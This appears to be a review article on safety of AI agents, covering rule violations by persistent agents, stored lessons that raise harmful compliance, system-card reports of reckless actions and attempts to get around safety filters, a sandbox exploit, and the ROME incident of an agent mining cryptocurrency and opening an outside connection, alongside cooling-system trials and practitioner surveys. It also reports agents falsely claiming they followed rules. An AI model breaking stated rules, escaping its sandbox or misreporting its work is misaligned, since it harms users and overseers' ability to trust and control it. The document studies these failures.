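In 98.3% of the violations of rules stated in documents under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model examined a sample of 98 of these violations and found that the agent had written the rule down in 87. In the payment scenario, Gemma 4 12B stopped twice, then used an option reserved for re-sending returned payments. When the user stated the same rule, the model kept refusing to pay despite all six reminders.

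Lee and colleagues compared the same model on the same task, so their results are good evidence that instructions to keep going cause more violations. The results don't show that reinforcement learning for task success has the same effect, because the researchers used prompts and automated messages to make the model persist and did not test models that had become persistent through training.

When agents persisted, the median number of tool calls per run also rose from 22 to 41, and median input tokens rose from 255,000 to 934,000. An agent could get a perfect success rate on these tasks only by breaking the rule every time.

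An agent can also have a low violation rate because it fails to do the task. The small model gpt-oss-20b often used no work tools, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to start. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In 12 of 20 sampled violations by Gemma 4 26B, the agent's final report stated that it had followed the rules.

The larger gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both benchmarks, broke rules in 36.2% of runs in the target scenarios. In *Unfinished-Bench*, its rate ranged from 12.9%, when the user stated the rule and there was no persistence, to 89.7%, when the rule was in a document and there was persistence. No single number therefore describes how often this model breaks rules. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, warns against treating one safety score as a substitute for another. For example, one test in the audit measures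 whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in recorded episodes, while another measures whether it will carry out harmful tasks itself.

### Stored lessons that favour completion

Some agents save notes on past tasks and consult them later, so their behaviour can change after release even though the model's parameters stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect lessons from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful requests. For each request, the agent retrieved the three most relevant lessons.

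On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, every model complied 6 to 14 percentage points more often after collecting lessons. Harmful compliance also rose on the other two benchmarks, one of which used household tasks. The researchers examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that most of the lessons described how to carry out a task. Such lessons seldom help an agent decide when to refuse.

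When GPT-4o added to its lessons as it worked, its harmful compliance on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51%. A longer prompt could have caused the same change, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of equal length. Harmful compliance was then 38%, which is strong evidence that the content of the lessons mattered.

Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem but made the agents turn down some harmless requests. The problem resembles the loss of safety in search agents trained only for accuracy, but it arose without training. The result concerns requests that were harmful from the start, so it doesn't show whether stored lessons make an agent more careless during ordinary work.

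### Rates in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from an Anthropic test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. This is a large improvement on one test, but the results don't show which change in training produced it.

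Anthropic says in its card for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model recognises these actions as wrong while taking them. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data, in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

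Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that during internal use the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain improper access to a service. It did so to finish the user's task, and such attempts made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives the same upper limit for similar behaviour. It also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

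The rate below 0.01% isn't directly comparable with the 43.6% in *Unfinished-Bench* because the two have different denominators. In every ruled task in that benchmark, the agent must choose between finishing and complying, but most ordinary completions probably involve no such conflict. A long task can also contain many completions. If a completion is one model response and a task takes 40 of them, about the median for persistent agents in *Unfinished-Bench*, then 10,000 tasks contain 400,000 completions. A rate of 0.01% would then mean up to 40 such attempts, plus any that the monitoring missed.

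## Field trials, incident reports and practitioner surveys

Benchmarks use tasks written for the purpose. Evidence about working systems comes from field trials, developers' incident reports, and surveys of the teams that run agents. A field trial can measure how much a method saved at one site. An incident report can establish that something happened, though rarely how often, and a survey records what teams say they do.

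### Two cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented trials of an agent that saves a resource under safety limits. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment company Trane let the agent run the chiller plants at two sites, where they cool the water that carries heat out of the buildings. One site was a university campus and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run.

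The reward at each step was the negative of the plant's energy use. Comfort, safety and the task itself were represented only as limits. Without limits on temperature, the highest-scoring policy would be to switch the plant off. The agent had 59 limits on its own settings, which it could check before acting, and 24 limits on sensor readings, which it had to predict.

The predictions came from an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn from the same records but start from different random parameters. At each step, the agent did the following:

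1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits.
2. For each combination, the ensemble predicted the plant's average power and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings would reach.
3. The agent discarded every combination that it expected to break a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and sometimes tried one whose energy use was uncertain.

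When the networks disagreed, the agent added a safety margin. For example, if the water must stay below 8 °C and the networks predict a peak of 7.8 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, a margin of one standard deviation raises the prediction to 8.1 °C and the agent discards the combination. Energy predictions had a similar margin, so a combination at 500 ± 10 kilowatts beat one at 495 ± 20. When the agent explored, it reversed the energy margin and favoured the more uncertain combination, but it still chose only among those that had passed the safety check.

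Weather and occupancy strongly affect a plant's energy use, so Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. Over any two weeks, each controller ran once on every day of the week. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This comparison matters as much as the savings, because an agent can easily save energy by letting a building get too warm.

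The savings could be higher or lower at other sites. Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, so an average plant might have more to gain. But the agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the machines run near capacity and leave the agent few choices. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so a site with a long summer might save less over a full year.

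The trials also can't show which part of the system produced the savings. The team never tested the agent with parts removed, because each version would have needed weeks of operation in varied weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) classifies the work as two live experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

### Why the trials used limits and several horizons

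Luo and colleagues could accept small violations of the limits on sensor readings, which would normally suit a penalty, but they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the buildings' facility managers. A facility manager can judge whether a situation is acceptable, but has no reason to know how many kilowatt-hours one degree of overheating is worth. With 24 readings, the managers would have needed 24 such values.

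The agent could not strictly guarantee that the readings would stay within the limits, because the readings depend on future weather and demand. It respected the limits only as far as its predictions were right. Trane's building software checked each action again and could change it. According to Rawat, control returned to the old controller when the agent found no safe action.

Writing the limits took a lot of work. Managers had never had to list them, and some combinations left the agent with no permitted action. The limits also ruled out some sensible actions that the old controller took. The team found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then relaxed the limits with Trane's engineers.

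The agent used separate prediction horizons for energy use and the limits because settings take effect at different speeds. A change in water flow takes effect in about five minutes, whereas a chiller that switches off may have to stay off for two hours. To switch one off safely, the agent has to predict whether the others can meet demand for the next 24 steps. A prediction of water flow that far ahead would depend mostly on settings the agent had not yet chosen.

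In the end, the team wrote rules by hand for the number of chillers and gave the learned part of the system a horizon of 15 minutes. The team left out the order in which chillers take turns, since balancing their use would have required planning weeks ahead. It used horizons with fixed ends instead of discounting, partly because facility managers found them easier to understand.

Because the networks predicted each reading's highest or lowest value instead of a total, every limit applied at every step.

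Early on, the safety check could have stopped working without anyone noticing, because the old controller nearly always chose the same settings. Networks trained on its records could predict well without using the settings. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every combination of settings, so the check passes all of them or none. Luo and colleagues tested the networks against a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low demand. They also trained the networks only on the agent's own records, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

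### Data centres and homes

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), reports a later trial in a working data centre. The agent learned from existing records before it took control, so it did not need to explore on live equipment. Over 2,000 hours of tests, it cut cooling energy by 14% to 21% and broke none of the operating limits. The researchers estimate that cooling takes 30% to 40% of a typical data centre's energy, so the saving would be about 4% to 8% of the total.

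A record of 2,000 hours without a violation is reassuring but short. If violations occurred at random, a system that averaged one every 670 hours, or about 13 per year of continuous operation, would still have about a 5% chance of completing 2,000 hours without one.

Google's better-known figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy announced in 2016, is weaker evidence. Lazic and colleagues criticised it in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), and Rawat doesn't count it as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning. The digital-twin paper lists safety during exploration, the amount of data needed and opaque policies as remaining obstacles, especially for supercomputer sites. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review from September, finds that evidence from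 deployments lags behind algorithm development. It also describes a method that corrected unsafe actions and had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on reward penalties.

Even less evidence comes from homes. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in residential buildings. They tested a reinforcement-learning controller and a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the house, in an occupied house in Indiana. They ran each for a month and compared both with a constant thermostat setting.

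| | Reinforcement learning | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-pump energy saved | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.6% to 38.3% | 4.4% to 30.9% |
| Discomfort reports | 3 | 0 |
| Estimated work to install in another house | 6 days | 9 days |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial does not show which controller saves more. The learning controller also kept the house cooler, which may account for some of its saving.

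Both controllers put a price on discomfort. Mulayim and colleagues chose the learning controller's price by hand from simulations and fixed it at $3 for each degree of deviation lasting an hour. Electricity cost $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, so one degree-hour of discomfort counted as much as 20 kilowatt-hours. The predictive controller adjusted its price every 12 hours, starting from the lowest value at which it predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied.

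This difference in how discomfort is penalized could explain more than the choice of algorithm does. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in a simulated Belgian house. At the highest penalty weight, three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Replacing the weighted penalty with a strict comfort limit changed energy use by 7% to 33%. As the weight rose, the energy needed to prevent one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold. The 2.8-point gap in the Indiana house is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

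Another problem is that trials covering only part of a building often overestimate savings, as the title of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) indicates. If an agent reduces heating on one floor, for example, warmth can leak in from the floors around it, so that floor's meter records a saving that the whole building may not have made.

Heating and cooling systems suit field trials because a meter can measure their energy use and a small constraint violation usually causes only discomfort. The results don't carry over easily to robots working near people, where a single violation can injure someone.

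### The ROME incident

In December 2025, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba released *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, an open language model for long software tasks. During training, agents write and run code inside sandboxes that should isolate them from other machines. A short passage in the report about safety data describes an incident that drew little attention until news outlets covered it in March 2026, including Axios in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

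Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in, but the alerts recurred over several training runs, at times that matched episodes in which an agent was calling tools and running code. According to the report, the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. It had also opened a connection that could give someone at an outside computer access to the server. Neither action was requested in the prompts or necessary for the task.

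The team learned of the cryptocurrency mining from the firewall rather than from its training curves. One would not expect the curves to show it, because ROME's training relied on tasks with automatic tests, and an episode that passed its tests while also mining would earn the same reward as one that only passed.

The cause is less certain than the report suggests. It calls the behaviour a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but it includes neither the logs nor the number of affected episodes. Commenters on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the passage appears in the section on preparing data, so the agent may have been one of the larger models that produced examples for ROME, not ROME itself. A reply in *sfv's Shortform* suggests that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. The outside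 connection would be far more useful to an attacker than to an agent already running on the server.

One LessWrong commenter also quotes a follow-up statement, attributed to Alibaba, that is hard to reconcile with the report. According to the statement, the agent was asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to find. This all happened in an isolated sandbox with no outside effect, according to the statement, but the report describes real GPU capacity lost to mining and higher operating costs.

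In both versions, an agent does something nobody requested, but only the report's version involves a real loss. Neither can be used to estimate how often this happens. Anthropic does give a rate for attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get around restrictions, which is under 0.01% of monitored completions.

The team responded mainly with new training data. It collected scenarios about harmful actions, overstepped boundaries and dishonest reporting, and planted hazards in ordinary tasks through prompts, code repositories and tools. In one code-editing task, for example, the agent can take a shortcut by changing protected system files. The team then produced model episodes without any of these faults for later training. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. The report's account of this work doesn't give incident rates from before and after, so it doesn't show how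 well the data worked.

### Whether a resource cost would have caught it

The resource measures in most language-model experiments would probably not have detected the mining. They count tokens, steps or tool calls, and an agent can use one call and a few dozen tokens to start a program that runs for hours without adding to any of these counts. That agent could appear to use fewer resources than one that made 20 calls to fix a bug.

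A penalty on GPU time could have caught the cryptocurrency mining if it had covered every process the agent started. Suppose an ordinary episode uses 2 GPU-minutes to run code, and one that starts a miner uses 8 GPUs for an hour, or 480 GPU-minutes. The difference would be obvious in a record of each episode, but it could be hard to see in the total for a large training cluster, where GPUs are busy all the time.

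If the meter worked, even a small penalty would discourage the mining during training. According to the report, mining did nothing for the task, so an episode with mining would always score lower than an otherwise identical one without it. The delivery robot's short route is a harder case because the hazard brings extra reward, which the penalty has to outweigh.

The penalty would still come too late to prevent mining in the first few episodes. Like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, it could also lead an agent that gained from mining to hide it. A meter that only raises an alarm avoids this problem, and it also detects mining by a malicious package, whose behavior a penalty on the agent cannot change.

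A resource cost would not have caught the outside connection, because opening one takes almost no computing power. A hazard cost could address it, but a network rule that blocks the connection would be better. ROME's sandbox software already had per-sandbox network rules, and the report doesn't explain why they didn't stop the traffic. The company's firewall caught it, possibly because the firewall ran separately from the training system.

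### How much freedom teams give their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked teams how they run language-model agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so the individual figures are based on fewer answers.

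Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most about 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than 5. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical need, then identifies risks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

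A step limit reduces both resource use and risk, since small chances of error add up over a long run. A person who checks the work every 10 steps can stop an early error from spoiling the rest.

Teams cared most about whether the agent works. When asked for their main priority in development, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The interviewed teams also put correct output ahead of security, and relied on the system's design to keep it secure. Some agents can read data but not change it, others work in a sandbox until their output passes checks, and others have only the access rights of the person using them.

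Delay mattered less to respondents than researchers often assume. Two-thirds accepted response times of minutes or longer, and 17% set no explicit limit. Many of their agents work in the background on jobs that would take a person much longer. Exceptions include agents that talk to customers by voice, for which delay is the main difficulty.

Cost was rarely the deciding factor either. Interviewed teams called running costs negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time the agent saves. Whether they are negligible depends on volume. Six dollars per task, close to Arena's median for Claude Opus 5.5, is little to pay for saving a doctor half an hour, but a million routine requests a month at that price would cost $6 million. One team with a heavy workload trained an open model to run on GPUs it already owned, and another sends simple subtasks to smaller models.

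Only one of the 20 interviewed teams used reinforcement learning for its own application, though three planned to. The survey therefore does not test the training methods that keep cost under a limit. Most teams preferred to write prompts for a supplier's model, because a team that trains its own version has to repeat the work when the supplier releases a new one. The teams mostly enforced limits with software and people outside the model.

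The figures are rough. Even in a random sample of 60, a result of 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and they present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as precise estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied agents that had reached users. Without comparable data on abandoned projects, the survey can't show that short runs and human checks helped the agents get that far.

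It is also a year old, and the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the 10-step figure may have risen since. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a literature survey from November, still includes human checkpoints and stopping conditions among the usual controls, and describes developers weighing results against delay and cost. In one of its cases, users complained that an agent missed information that was easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether bad queries, poor sources or failed tools were to blame until it began recording each step in production.

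Teams also need such records to measure cost per success or count violations, and many have no standard way to do either. Three-quarters of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. In some jobs the feedback is slow, as when a mistake in an insurance request is discovered only after a payment fails or a patient's approval is late.

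People who give an agent more freedom also need to state requirements that a human colleague might discover by asking. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested 15 models on a real company's project to turn plain-language questions into database queries, with some requirements withheld. The strongest models recovered over 80% of the withheld requirements, and open-weight models about half, but only 25% of the attempts to deliver a system met all three acceptance criteria. The agents also left much of their available computing power unused. This was a single project, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The researchers recommend that people review the requirements and the plan before work starts and explicitly state hardware, budgets and production checks.
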